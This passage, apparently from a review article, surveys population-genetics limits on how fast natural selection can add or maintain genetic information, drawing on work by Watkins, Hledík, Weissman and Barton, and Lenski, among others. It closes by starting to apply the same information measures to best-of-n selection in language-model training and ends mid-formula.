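The middle column assumes that the fittest person is 5 standard deviations above average. For a billion people, 6 would be more accurate, but would raise the last figure only to 11. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues also think that Graur counted each site twice, once for each copy of the genome. Even corrected for this, the load formula would still require about 28 children per couple for the 8.2 per cent found by Rands and colleagues, at a harmful-mutation rate of five in a billion per base. Humans have survived with far fewer, so the formula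 cannot reliably show how much of our DNA is useful.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues conclude that load does not restrict the functional share of the genome to a low figure. They take no position on the true share, and they find many of the other criticisms of ENCODE's 80 per cent estimate well founded. One difficulty for that estimate is that half to two thirds of the genome consists of inactive transposable elements, stretches of DNA that once copied themselves from place to place.

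Like Ewens's earlier objection, their argument applies best to soft selection, where people compete with one another. It applies less well to a mutation that stops an embryo from developing, because the embryo dies however many mutations its rivals have, and the parents must replace it.

### What upkeep leaves for adaptation

Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, accept that comparisons with an ideal person are misleading, but think Galeota-Sprung and colleagues assumed mutations that were too mild. Estimates of the average harm from a single copy of a harmful mutation in humans range from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent, whereas the table above uses 0.5 per cent. With these larger effects, two people would typically have differed in fitness by 15 to 40 per cent in ancestral conditions.

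Each person is estimated to have 2 to 10 new harmful mutations. The lower figure comes from comparing inactive transposable elements with the rest of the genome. The rest has evolved 5.7 per cent more slowly, which suggests that selection has removed 5.7 per cent of the mutations there, or about 2.1 per person per generation.

To measure how much this upkeep slows adaptation, they simulated 20,000 people with 23 pairs of chromosomes, who passed on their DNA in blocks as real people do. Compared with a population that had no harmful mutations, adaptation to a changing environment was about 13 per cent slower with 2 new harmful mutations per person, 35 per cent slower with 5, and 55 per cent slower with 10. Upkeep is therefore a serious burden, but it did not stop adaptation even at the highest mutation rate simulated.

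The simulated populations lost some useful bases, although Yudkowsky's argument had required every one to stay intact. In one run of 200,000 generations, 56,255 harmful mutations and 6,387 beneficial ones spread to the whole population. The beneficial ones had about a hundred times as much effect on average, so they could make up for the damage despite being far fewer. How much faster a real population can improve depends on how often beneficial mutations arise and how much they help. Both numbers are very uncertain for humans.

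## 2008 to 2022: a general bound that grows with population size

By the end of 2007, simulations had shown that a sexual population can maintain far more information than the rule of one death per mutation allows, but there was no general limit to replace that rule. In 2022, Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit on how fast a population can gain information, building on several earlier papers.

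In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), the computer scientist Chris Watkins imagined a prisoner, Alice, who can send a message to Bob only by catching fruit flies in her cell and selectively breeding them for many generations. On an agreed day she releases the last generation, and Bob catches one fly, sequences its genome and decodes the message. Watkins treated the maximum information Alice can send this way as the maximum that selection can put into a genome. Drift cannot inflate this figure, because Alice does not control drift.

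Bob may catch only one fly because Watkins wanted to measure the information needed to build an organism, which every member of a species must have. If Bob could catch many flies, Alice could encode a message in the proportions of different flies within a single generation, but each fly would carry only a tiny part of it.

In his model, the message is an ideal genome of L two-state sites. Alice always breeds the half of her flies that match it best, and mutation flips each site with probability u. She can breed flies that match the ideal exactly if the genome is short enough for more than half of the flies to inherit it without errors. The longest such genome has about ln 2/u sites, or 693 bits when u is one in a thousand.

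Longer genomes hold far more information, even though Alice can no longer control every site. With a million sites and the same error rate, by Watkins's equations, flies match the ideal at only 68 per cent of their sites. Each site then carries about a tenth of a bit, so the whole genome carries about 100,000 bits. For very long genomes the total levels off at 0.115/u². Wei Dai had found the same dependence on the error rate in Yudkowsky's simulation. Without sex, the capacity is only of the order of log(N)/u, where N is the population size.

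According to Hledík and colleagues, Peck and Waxman also found, in *Is Life Impossible?* (2010), that recombination lets a species maintain more information than the older limits allow. In *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* (2016), the evolutionary geneticist Nick Barton argued that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts on each allele about as weakly as drift does.

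Barton also tested the objection that genes interact. He simulated 100 organisms, each with a single copy of 3,000 loci, and gave the loci strong random interactions. In 100 generations, selection moved the average of a trait by about 11 of its original genetic standard deviations. The additive variance was then only 25 per cent lower than it would have been under drift alone, which left plenty of variation for further progress. Interactions with a consistent direction would have a larger effect. Barton (2022) adds in *The "New Synthesis"* that arbitrary interactions do make selection less efficient.

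### Population, genome and phenotype

Hledík and colleagues apply relative information to three kinds of outcome:

- D(X) compares possible states of the whole population, each described by the frequency of every genotype.
- D(G) compares the genomes that a random member of the population might have.
- D(Z) compares the phenotypes that a random member might have, for one trait or for many.

The three always satisfy D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z). Given the frequencies in a population, the chance of drawing a particular genome is its frequency, whether selection or drift produced that frequency. Selection therefore affects the drawn genome only through the state of the population, and a single draw can lose information about that state but cannot add any. The same reasoning applies to phenotypes, because a given genome has the same chance of producing each phenotype with or without selection.

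Hledík's doctoral thesis, *Genetic information and biological optimization* (2024), gives an example with one locus, 40 organisms that each carry a single copy of it, a selective advantage of 5 per cent and a mutation rate of one in 200. After many generations, D(X) is 0.8 bits and D(G) is 0.4 bits. D(X) is larger because selection also reduces the variety within the population, which cannot be seen in one random genome. D(Z) is lower than D(G) if chance events in development make the same genome produce different bodies.

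A limit on D(X) therefore also limits how much information genomes and phenotypes can contain. The limit is loose because D(X) includes information encoded in the proportions of different flies, which Watkins had excluded.

### The cost of choosing a parent

The selection cost per parent, C, is the relative information between parents chosen by selection and parents chosen at random. If a fraction x(g) of the population has genotype g, and w(g) is that genotype's fitness divided by the population's average, then

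C = Σ x(g) w(g) log₂ w(g).

If only the best half breed, and all of them breed equally, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest. The best half contributes ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and the rest contribute nothing, so C is 1 bit. If only the best quarter breed, C is 2 bits. C is much smaller when selection is milder. If half the population is 10 per cent fitter than average and the other half 10 per cent less fit, C is 0.007 bits.

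C is at most V/ln 2, where V is the variance in relative fitness. Under weak selection, C is about half that, V/(2 ln 2).

Fecundity also limits C, which cannot exceed log₂ R, where R is the highest possible ratio of an individual's expected offspring to the average. In a stable sexual population the average parent has two surviving offspring, so if no pair can raise more than four, R is 2 and C is at most 1 bit. This is Worden's limit, applied to the choice of one parent instead of the progress of the whole species.

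When selection differs between males and females, Hledík adds the cost of selection for each sex. If a farmer breeds from the best half of the cows and the best 1 in 1,024 of the bulls, the cost per calf is 1 bit for its mother plus 10 bits for its father, or 11 bits in total.

C depends only on fitness differences between genotypes that exist in the population. It therefore avoids Ewens's objection to Haldane's ideal animal.

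### The bound and its proof

The theorem is that the information gained in one generation satisfies

ΔD(X) ≤ kNC,

where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C is averaged over the states that the population might be in. For 1,000 sexual organisms of which the best half breed, the limit is 2,000 bits per generation.

The proof starts from the chain rule for relative information. Selection affects both the present state of the population and the next one, and its total effect on the pair can be added up in either order:

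D(now) + D(next | now) = D(next) + D(now | next).

Here D(next | now) is the effect of selection on the next generation when the present one is known. D(now | next) is its effect on which present state probably came before a known next generation. Rearranging gives the information gained:

D(next) − D(now) = D(next | now) − D(now | next).

Relative information is never negative, so the gain is at most D(next | now).

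The other half of the proof shows that D(next | now) is at most kNC. Producing N offspring takes kN choices of parent, where k is 1 for an asexual population and 2 for a sexual one. Mutation and recombination then follow the same rules with or without selection, so selection influences the next generation only through those choices. Each choice contributes C bits, and because the choices are independent, their contributions add up to kNC.

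The argument holds regardless of how genes interact, how thoroughly mating mixes them or whether an animal's fitness depends on its competitors. But the factor k depends on when selection happens. If selection acts on the young instead of on prospective parents, Hledík's thesis gives a limit of N times the cost among the young, whether reproduction is sexual or asexual.

A population may gain much less than the bound allows. In the model with 1,000 good-or-bad sites, where the fitter half of the young survive, relative information grows by at most about 24 bits per generation. The bound for 1,000 survivors is 1,000 bits.

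Asexual populations fall especially far short of the bound. Barton writes that the rate of gain is proportional to population size in sexual populations, but only to its logarithm in asexual ones. An asexual genome has only one ancestor in each past generation, and choosing one individual out of 10,000 takes only 13 bits.

### What it costs to favour one allele

Kimura and Worden had limited the gain roughly to the cost itself, without the factor N. Hledík and colleagues explain the difference by following one beneficial allele that starts as a single copy in a single-copy population. Drift alone would fix it with probability 1/N. If selection raises that probability to P, the information eventually gained is

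D = P log₂(NP) + (1 − P) log₂[N(1 − P)/(N − 1)].

The table gives results for a population of 100, using the standard approximation for an allele's chance of fixation. The cost is C summed over all generations until the allele is fixed or lost, averaged over possible histories.

| Advantage of the allele | Chance of fixation | Information gained (bits) | Total cost | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
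| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.00007 | 0.0000007 | 100 |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.009 | 0.00009 | 95 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 0.08 | 0.001 | 77 |
| Only carriers breed | 100% | 6.64 | 6.64 | 1 |

Weak selection on one allele gains almost N bits per unit of the cost of selection, because it gains very little information but its cost is tiny. Selection that makes fixation certain in one generation gains the most information, but only one bit per unit of cost.

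In the last row, one individual is the parent of all 100 offspring. Each choice of parent adds log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, to NC, for a total of 664 bits. Under drift alone, the probability of choosing that individual all 100 times would be one in 100¹⁰⁰. But the only lasting result is that the allele is fixed, which would happen one time in 100 under drift, so the population gains 6.64 bits. The other 99 per cent of the 664 bits went into making the allele spread in one generation instead of over many. Under weak selection, the allele takes a path that could easily have occurred by drift, and nearly all of NC goes into changing the outcome.

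Hledík and colleagues also looked for the least total selection needed to reach a given chance of fixation. The best policy is to relax selection as the allele becomes common, because it is then unlikely to be lost. This considerably reduces the selection needed, but never below the limit set by the theorem.

Animal breeders already had a related result from 1960, when Alan Robertson showed that weak selection on a population's existing variation can eventually change a trait by 2N times as much as it does in the first generation. Barton explains that drift takes about 2N generations to use up the variation, and selection only slightly biases which alleles become fixed. Over thousands of loci, these small biases can add up to a large change.

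Worden's limit, like Kimura's, leaves out drift. Worden claimed that it also held in finite populations, but Hledík shows that it does not. Drift removes genetic variation, so the members of a small population become more alike even without selection. As they become more alike, Worden's measure of information in the genome can rise even though the cost of selection is zero. Hledík finds that the limit does hold without drift or recombination.

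### 600 million bits in a million generations

To show how permissive the bound is, Hledík and colleagues considered a sexual population of 10,000, roughly the size often assumed for our ancestors, with a cost of 0.03 bits per parent. The limit is then

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation,

or 600 million bits in a million generations. This is a tenth of the 6 billion bits that the human genome could hold. Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation would give 290,000 bits in the same time.

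A cost of 0.03 bits does not require extreme selection. Hledík and colleagues give the corresponding variance in relative fitness as 0.018, but their own formula for weak selection gives about 0.042. The higher figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 per cent, which is plausible for humans if Matheson, Hernández and colleagues are right about harmful mutations. But selection would need much of that variation to remove those mutations, and only the remainder could add information.

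Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that our ancestors gained 600 million bits in this way. Some of the selection was probably strong, and so gained fewer bits per unit of cost. Selection may also have changed direction and undone earlier adaptation, and both the original change and its reversal would have used up part of the total. Barton's review supports the first reason. He concluded that most of the variance in fitness may come from alleles under selection much stronger than drift, though weakly selected alleles may still account for a substantial amount of adaptation.

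The supply of mutations is another obstacle. In simulations of one locus with continuing mutation, information builds up over roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate. At a rate of one error per 100 million bases, this takes 100 million generations, a hundred times longer than the example allows. A population that already varies at many sites can respond much sooner, but human genomes vary at relatively few.

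The theorem therefore removes the general limit of one bit per generation for a gene pool, but does not show that any species has gained hundreds. It also changes the comparison with engineering less than the factor N suggests, because each choice of parent still contributes at most C, however large the population is. If the best half breed, C is one bit, so a sexual population of 10,000 needs 20,000 choices of parent to gain up to 20,000 bits per generation. A larger population gains information faster because it tests more genomes at once, as a company might by testing more prototypes.

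### Two other speed limits

In 2010 Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig derived a different limit on information from fitness flux, their term for the rate at which a population climbs towards higher fitness. The two limits differ most once adaptation has stopped. Fitness flux and the limit based on it are then zero on average, while C stays positive because selection is still removing new harmful mutations. Early in adaptation, the limit based on C is stricter, by a factor of about four when mutation has a negligible effect. The fitness-flux limit also holds only if, without selection, every change in the population would happen as often as its reverse. Hledík notes that this is rare when many loci recombine.

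Physicists have also derived limits on how fast a trait can change, rather than how fast information can grow. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2022) starts from a known inequality. The average of any trait can change per generation by at most the trait's standard deviation multiplied by the standard deviation of fitness. If the standard deviation of fitness is 20 per cent per generation and that of height is 7 centimetres, average height can change by at most 1.4 centimetres per generation.

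MacKay's square-root result comes close to this limit. When half the young die, relative fitness has a standard deviation of 1, so the inequality allows the average number of good sites to rise by one standard deviation per generation. In his model it rises by 0.8 standard deviations.

Hoshino and colleagues then separate selection from mutation. How fast selection changes a trait depends on how strongly the trait is correlated with growth rate, and mutation can add or subtract only a limited amount. For many traits, this gives a stricter limit when selection is much stronger than mutation. In a numerical example with growth rates up to 100 times the mutation rates, the new limit was the stricter one early in the population's evolution. Their model leaves out drift and sex, and its limits do not depend on population size, so they cannot replace the kNC bound.

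### The cost of maintaining information

There is no equally general theorem for maintenance. Hledík and colleagues describe one as out of reach for now, but they calculate how many bits a population can maintain for each unit of C it incurs every generation.

Suppose first that selection is strong and removes every harmful mutation as soon as it appears. A two-state locus then holds 1 bit. In a single-copy population, mutation spoils Nμ copies of the locus per generation, and excluding one individual out of N from breeding costs about 1/(N ln 2). The total cost is μ/ln 2 per generation, so selection maintains

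ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost.

This is the old rule of one death per mutation, and population size has no effect on it. At an error rate of one in 100 million, it allows 69 million bits per unit of cost.

Now suppose that selection is weaker than drift and that mutations are rare. The population is usually fixed for one allele or the other, and selection makes the better allele only slightly more likely. Its probability rises from ½ by about Ns/2, which corresponds to N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits. The cost is about Nμs²/(2 ln 2), because fitness varies only while both alleles are present. The selection coefficient s cancels out, which leaves

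N/μ bits per unit of cost.

This is N/ln 2 times as many as under strong selection, or about 14,000 times for a population of 10,000. When mutation is frequent, the more accurate formula is N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)]. In large populations this approaches 1/(4μ²), which Watkins had already found.

One weakly selected locus contributes almost nothing by itself, so Hledík and colleagues simulated 1,000 of them in a population of 40 organisms, each with a single copy of its genome. The organisms reproduced sexually, with free recombination. Each good allele raised fitness by 1 per cent, and mutation flipped one site in 2,000 per generation. The organisms would have averaged 500 good alleles without selection. Selection eventually maintained 88 bits of information about the number of good alleles in the population.

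Each locus held only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to having the good allele about 67 per cent of the time. Selection would be hard to detect from any one locus, but a random genome would have about 670 good alleles out of 1,000 only once in roughly 2⁸⁸ attempts.

Maintaining the 88 bits had a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation, so each unit of cost maintained about 71,000 bits. The formula for weak selection predicts 74,000. The formula for strong selection predicts that the same total cost would have maintained fewer than 2 bits.

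A second set of simulations, with 10,000 loci, showed when this efficiency declines. With free recombination and weak selection, the population maintained about as much information as if every locus had evolved separately. Once the cost of selection reached about 0.1 bits per generation, interference between loci became noticeable. Good alleles often disappeared because they happened to be in genomes with many bad ones. Extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection because it eliminated too much of the population's variety. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every level of cost.

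For a population of 10,000 and an error rate of one in 100 million, N/μ is a trillion bits per unit of cost, far more than the human genome could hold. If each of the genome's 3 billion bases held a tenth of a bit, the total would be 300 million bits, one and a half times Yudkowsky's maximum. Under weak selection and free recombination, the cost of maintaining this information would be about 0.0003 bits per generation. Under strong selection, the cost would be 4.3 bits, and each couple would need about 40 children.

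Real genomes probably fall short of the formula for weak selection. Human DNA is inherited in large blocks, genes interact, and some parts of the genome are under strong selection. Hledík and colleagues therefore do not estimate how much information any real species holds. Barton and Watkins both suggest that some biological functions, such as controlling when and where genes are active, may be spread thinly over many loci, but Watkins did not know whether such arrangements tend to evolve.

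The result affects the dispute over ENCODE because the share of DNA under detectable selection is a poor measure of how much information the genome contains. Hledík and colleagues expect DNA under detectable selection to hold less than 2 bits per base, since other sequences could often perform the same function. DNA without detectable selection could still hold considerable information in total, though each base would contribute only a small fraction of a bit.

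## 2012 to 2026: how fast real populations adapt

The kNC bound would allow a population of 10,000 people to gain hundreds of bits per generation, but it does not account for where alleles lie on the chromosomes. People inherit DNA in large blocks, so two useful alleles that arise near each other on a chromosome, but in different people, may compete for many generations before anyone inherits both. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations*, calculated how much this interference slows adaptation.

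### Room for 17 sweeps per generation

Geneticists measure distance along a chromosome in centimorgans. Two loci are one centimorgan apart if a crossover separates them in 1 per cent of eggs or sperm, and 100 centimorgans make a Morgan. The human genome is about 3,500 centimorgans long, so one centimorgan averages a little under a million bases.

A new beneficial mutation is most likely to be lost while it is rare. Suppose another beneficial allele is already sweeping through the population at a nearby locus, and the new mutation arises in an animal that lacks it. As the sweep replaces that stretch of DNA throughout the population, the new mutation will disappear too unless a crossover puts both alleles on the same chromosome in time. A mutation that arises on a chromosome that already carries the sweeping allele benefits from the sweep, but averaged over all mutations, this gain is much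 smaller than the loss.

The selection coefficient cancels out, as it did in Haldane's cost. A strongly favoured allele interferes with a longer stretch of DNA, because crossovers have less time to break the stretch up, but its sweep ends sooner. What matters is how many sweeps start per Morgan per generation. If a single-copy population of N has U new beneficial mutations per genome per generation, each with advantage s, it would complete Λ₀ = 2NUs sweeps per generation without interference. With interference, Weissman and Barton's approximate result is

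Λ = Λ₀ / (1 + 2Λ₀/R),

where R is the length of the map in Morgans. However many mutations arise, Λ cannot exceed R/2, which is one sweep per centimorgan every 200 generations. For the human map of 35 Morgans the ceiling is 17.5 sweeps per generation.

| Sweeps per generation without interference | Sweeps per generation with interference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 17.5 | 8.75 |
| 35 | 11.7 |
| 350 | 16.7 |
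| 3,500 | 17.4 |

Simulations agreed with the formula up to roughly one sweep per Morgan in the left-hand column, or 35 for humans. Beyond that, the simulated rate of sweeps slowly rose past the ceiling. Weissman and Hallatschek explained why in *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes* (2013), which treats the genome as a chain of short blocks. Crossovers within a block are so rare that its alleles compete as if the organism were asexual, while separate blocks evolve almost independently.

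Their equations can be applied to a population of a million in which each beneficial mutation gives a 1 per cent advantage and one arises per thousand Morgans copied. The blocks are then about a tenth of a centimorgan long, and the population completes 1.15 sweeps per Morgan per generation. That is about 40 sweeps per generation on a human-sized map, compared with 700 without interference. Ten times as many beneficial mutations would raise this only to about 65, but doubling the recombination rate would roughly double the rate of adaptation.

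Kimura's measure is based on the improbability of the starting frequency, and it gives 13.3 bits for a sweep from a single copy in a population of 10,000. At 17.5 sweeps per generation, that is about 230 bits. Relative information gives less, because a few of the mutations would have spread by drift anyway and most of the others are lost despite selection. If a mutation has a 2 per cent chance of fixation, each completed sweep yields about 6 bits, and 17.5 sweeps yield about 110. Near the ceiling, interference makes the chance of fixation much lower than 2 per cent, so the yield per sweep is lower still.

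Weissman and Barton describe their model as a best case, in which harmful mutations never occur, useful ones never run out, and useful alleles keep their value when combined. But the model is too strict to serve as a limit on information, because it counts only new mutations that spread to the whole population. An allele that is already common is unlikely to disappear, so selection can slightly shift the frequencies of thousands of such alleles, as in MacKay's model, without any of them spreading to the whole population.

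### Fitness differences in wild birds and mammals

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a theorem that offers a way to measure adaptation without counting alleles. According to the theorem, the proportional rise in average fitness that selection causes in one generation equals the additive genetic variance in relative fitness.

Suppose half a population has 10 per cent more offspring than average and half has 10 per cent fewer, and the offspring fully inherit the difference. The variance in relative fitness is 0.1², or 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 55 per cent of the population, so average fitness rises from 1 to 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9, or 1.01. This 1 per cent increase equals the variance.

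*Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) estimated this variance in 19 wild populations of 15 bird and mammal species. Field biologists had followed the populations for 11 to 63 years and counted the lifetime offspring of 249,430 animals, including the many that died young. The researchers used family trees to estimate how much more alike relatives were than unrelated animals in their number of offspring. They allowed for inbreeding, immigration, mothers and year of birth, which can also affect how alike relatives are. Most earlier studies had assumed that fitness follows a bell curve, which fits badly when most animals leave no young and a few leave many.

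The selection cost per parent, C, follows from the variance by the formula for weak selection. For the median population it is

C = V/(2 ln 2) = 0.100/1.386 = 0.072 bits.

| | Heritable variance in fitness (V) | Expected rise in fitness per generation | C, in bits per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 19 populations | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| Median of earlier studies | 0.0225 | 2% | 0.016 |
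| Median of the 19 | 0.100 | 10% | 0.072 |
| Average of the 19 | 0.185 | 18.5% | 0.13 |
| Highest of the 19 | 0.497 | 50% | 0.36 |

These bits measure relative information in the choice of one parent. The last row is the least reliable because a variance of 0.497 is too high to count as weak selection. At the median, C is more than twice the 0.03 bits in Hledík and colleagues' example. For 10,000 animals with that value of C, the kNC bound would be about 1,400 bits per generation.

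The evidence for any heritable variance was clear in only about half of the populations. The variance may be close to zero in the common tern. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, studied about 6,000 terns over 28 years. They split lifetime fitness into two components, an excess of birds with no offspring and the number of offspring among the rest. Their best estimate of the heritable variance was effectively zero for both, but the estimates were very uncertain. Their simulations suggested that they had enough data to detect a variance of 0.05 in the first component but not in the second.

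None of the 19 populations grew as Fisher's theorem would predict if nothing opposed selection, even where the variance is large. If fitness rose by 10 per cent per generation, it would be 2.6 times as high after ten generations, and the population should then grow exponentially. Bonnet and colleagues infer that harmful mutations, immigrants with less suitable genes or a worsening environment cancelled the gains. They think many of the populations would have grown more slowly or shrunk without the adaptation.

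Individual traits also change more slowly than the variance in fitness allows. With a variance of 0.185, a trait with a heritability of 0.3 could change by at most √(0.3 × 0.185), or 0.24 standard deviations, per generation. About nine in ten rates measured in nature are below 0.03 standard deviations. This may be partly because selection acts on many traits at once and moves each only a little, and because environmental changes can hide genetic changes in the opposite direction.

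Rapid adaptation in single traits is nevertheless well documented. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* lists cases in which wild populations evolved tolerance of polluted soil, drought, predators or herbicides within 5 to 20 generations. If one resistance allele went from 1 to 99 per cent of a population in 20 generations, its carriers would need about 58 per cent more surviving offspring than non-carriers. The gain by Kimura's measure would be log₂(99), or 6.6 bits, about a third of a bit per generation.

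### Seventy-five thousand generations of bacteria

The longest direct record of adaptation comes from the microbiologist Richard Lenski, who in 1988 started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one strain. *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* reports that the populations have passed 75,000 generations. The bacteria live in flasks with a little glucose, and every day someone moves 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold to about 500 million cells. That takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100). The bacteria are strictly asexual, and all their genetic variation comes from new mutations.

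Death in the daily transfer is almost entirely accidental, because 99 of every 100 cells are discarded at random. This is a cull of 6.6 bits, or exactly 1 bit per generation, but selection works only through differences in how fast the cells multiply between transfers.

Lenski and his colleagues estimated from the way fitness rose that each population had an average of 3.7 sweeps in the first 2,000 generations, or one every 540 generations. Sequencing later found about 7.5 mutations per population over the same period, or one every 270 generations. There was strong evidence that many of these were beneficial, but others may have spread only because they were in the same genomes as beneficial ones. Haldane's figure of 300 generations lies between these two rates by coincidence.

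A new mutation starts in one cell of a population that grows from 5 million just after a transfer to 500 million just before the next. By Kimura's measure, its sweep is therefore worth between 22 and 29 bits. The 3.7 sweeps in 2,000 generations add up to between 82 and 107 bits, or about 0.05 bits per generation. Counting all 7.5 mutations as separate successes would raise this to at most 0.11. The population thus turned between a twentieth and a ninth of its 1 bit of culling per generation into genetic change.

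Lenski had expected useful mutations to be rare in populations of this size, but they turned out to be abundant, so a shortage of them cannot be the main reason for the slow start. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* reports an experiment that varied the daily dilution. After 150 transfers, bacteria diluted 100-fold or 1,000-fold were fitter than bacteria diluted 8-fold. A model with many competing mutations predicted this result, but a model in which populations wait for one useful mutation at a time did not. Without sex, useful mutations that arise in different bacteria compete with one another, and many are lost.

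Beneficial mutations became scarcer as the bacteria adapted. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) disrupted every gene in bacteria from different stages of the first 50,000 generations and measured the effect on fitness. The share of harmful disruptions hardly changed, but the share of beneficial ones declined sharply. Fitness has still kept rising, and an analysis revisited in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* found no sign that it was approaching a maximum after 50,000 generations.

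A new environment can return adaptation to its early pace. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, bacteria short of nitrogen instead of glucose became 56 per cent fitter in 1,000 generations. Lenski's populations took at least 20,000 generations to gain as much. In the same study, bacteria that evolved for 1,000 generations in Lenski's usual medium showed no significant gain.

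Some improvements are rare even in populations this large. The medium has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. In 75,000 generations, only one of the 12 populations has evolved the ability to do so.

### Maize and flies under selection by people

Breeders can select far more consistently than nature does. In a long-running experiment in Illinois, they have selected maize for high oil content. Weissman and Barton recount that after 70 generations, geneticists crossed the selected line with a control line and identified 50 regions of the genome that affected oil content.

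If each region stands for one allele that selection fixed, the line completed 50/70, or about 0.7, sweeps per generation, more than 200 times Haldane's pace. By Kimura's measure, that would be 0.7 bits per generation if every allele started at a frequency of 50 per cent, which counts for 1 bit each, and 4.7 bits per generation if they all started at 1 per cent.

Both figures overstate selection's effect if drift fixed some of the alleles, and drift is strong in maize lines because very few plants are parents of each generation. Weissman and Barton argue that much of the long response must have come from new mutations, because such a small population soon loses its initial variation. They could not tell whether interference had slowed the response, but they expect that interference would hinder attempts to speed it up by enlarging the population. They also warn that experiments of this kind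 can detect at most about fifty sweeps over some tens of generations, so the sustainable long-term rate is still unknown.

Counting completed sweeps can also understate how much a population has adapted. In another experiment they describe, biologists selected fruit flies for fast development for 600 generations. Several dozen regions of the genome changed in the same direction in replicate populations, but none showed the complete loss of variation that a finished sweep leaves. Suppose that 36 alleles each rose in frequency from 50 to 80 per cent. There would be no completed sweeps, but the relative information, treating the sites as independent, would be 0.28 bits per allele, or 10 bits in total, which is less than 0.02 bits per generation. If the useful alleles were instead very numerous and had very small effects, the flies could have gained much more information, but each change would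 be hard to detect.

Similarly, Weissman and Barton note that human populations on different continents have hardly any fixed genetic differences between them, even though they have adapted extensively to different conditions.

### Where the rest of the selection goes

Selection is much weaker than fecundity would permit because most variation in fitness comes from luck and circumstance. In Bonnet and colleagues' 19 populations, genes accounted for only about 3 per cent of that variation on average, and for less than 1 per cent in 11 of them. A population with their average heritable variance of 0.185 and this 3 per cent share would have a total variance of about 6.2. If all of that were genetic, C could be as high as log₂(1 + 6.2), or 2.8 bits per parent, which is about twenty times the actual 0.13 bits.

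Selective breeding loses bits in the same way. If a farmer keeps the better half of a herd, judged by a trait with a heritability of 0.3, the selection amounts to 1 bit. The chosen animals average 0.8 standard deviations above the herd's mean for the trait, but only 0.3 of the trait's variance is genetic, so the heritable variance in relative fitness is about 0.8² × 0.3, or 0.19. C is then 0.14 bits, almost the same as the average for the wild populations.

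Much of what remains goes into preventing fitness from declining. An allele with advantage s adds about s to the average fitness of a population by the time it is fixed. If the median variance of 0.100 went entirely into a steady stream of sweeps with a 1 per cent advantage, ten would finish per generation, more than half the ceiling for a human-sized genetic map. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, a hundred would finish, far above the ceiling. More likely, a large part of the variance consists of harmful mutations that selection is removing and alleles that are useful in some years and harmful in others. Bonnet and colleagues' data cannot separate the two. In simulations of human populations by Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, harmful mutations alone slowed adaptation by 13 to 55 per cent.

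The supply of mutations affects the rate of adaptation more in some species than in others. Rousselle, Simion and colleagues (2020), in *Is adaptation limited by mutation?*, compared 50 species from ten groups of animals and estimated how fast the proteins of each had changed through adaptation. They used the variation within species to estimate how much change to expect without adaptation, then subtracted that from the total difference between species. Among primates, rodents and ants, which have little genetic diversity, the more diverse species adapted faster, as expected if adaptation has to wait for mutations. Among flies, mussels and butterflies, diversity made almost no difference. The link between diversity and adaptation was clear only when the researchers left out mutations that a bias in DNA repair can spread without selection.

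Across whole groups, however, primates and ants had, if anything, higher rates of adaptive change than mussels and flies, despite having much smaller populations. Rousselle and colleagues suggest that small populations accumulate harmful mutations by drift, which creates opportunities for new mutations to compensate for the damage. Some of the adaptation in primates may therefore consist of these compensating mutations.

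In a species like ours, useful mutations are so rare that sweeps interfere with each other very little. A single-copy population of 10,000 would reach half the ceiling of 17.5 sweeps per generation only if about one newborn in 11 carried a new mutation with an advantage of 1 per cent. The simulations by Matheson, Hernández and colleagues completed about 0.03 beneficial sweeps per generation. At that rate, the loss from interference is about 0.2 per cent according to Weissman and Barton's formula.

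Fruit flies have far larger populations, but their average rate of adaptive change since two common species diverged is also well below the level at which Weissman and Barton expect interference to matter. *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (2013) concludes the same about most species that always reproduce sexually, unless their sweeps cluster in a few regions of the genome. Weissman and Barton add that such averages probably understate interference. Useful alleles may be concentrated where there is little recombination, and an allele that rises to 50 per cent and then falls back interferes with its neighbours but does not count as a sweep.

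Interference slows adaptation more in organisms that rarely mix their genes. HIV recombines, but not in every generation, and Weissman and Barton cite one estimate that interference makes its adaptation about four times slower during the chronic stage of infection.

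## 2017 to 2026: how many bits neural network training gets from each trial

In nature, a genome's only test is the life of the organism that carries it, and the result is the number of surviving offspring. Engineers who train neural networks also run trials and make changes based on the results, so the same measures of information apply. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes text one token at a time. Developers first pretrain it on vast amounts of existing text, then fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters further for particular tasks.

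### Keeping the best of n answers

The closest counterpart to a cull is to have a language model write n answers to one question, score them and keep the best. Imagine all its possible answers in order of score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between. The best of n falls at position u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is highest near 1. The relative information between the chosen answer and a random one is then

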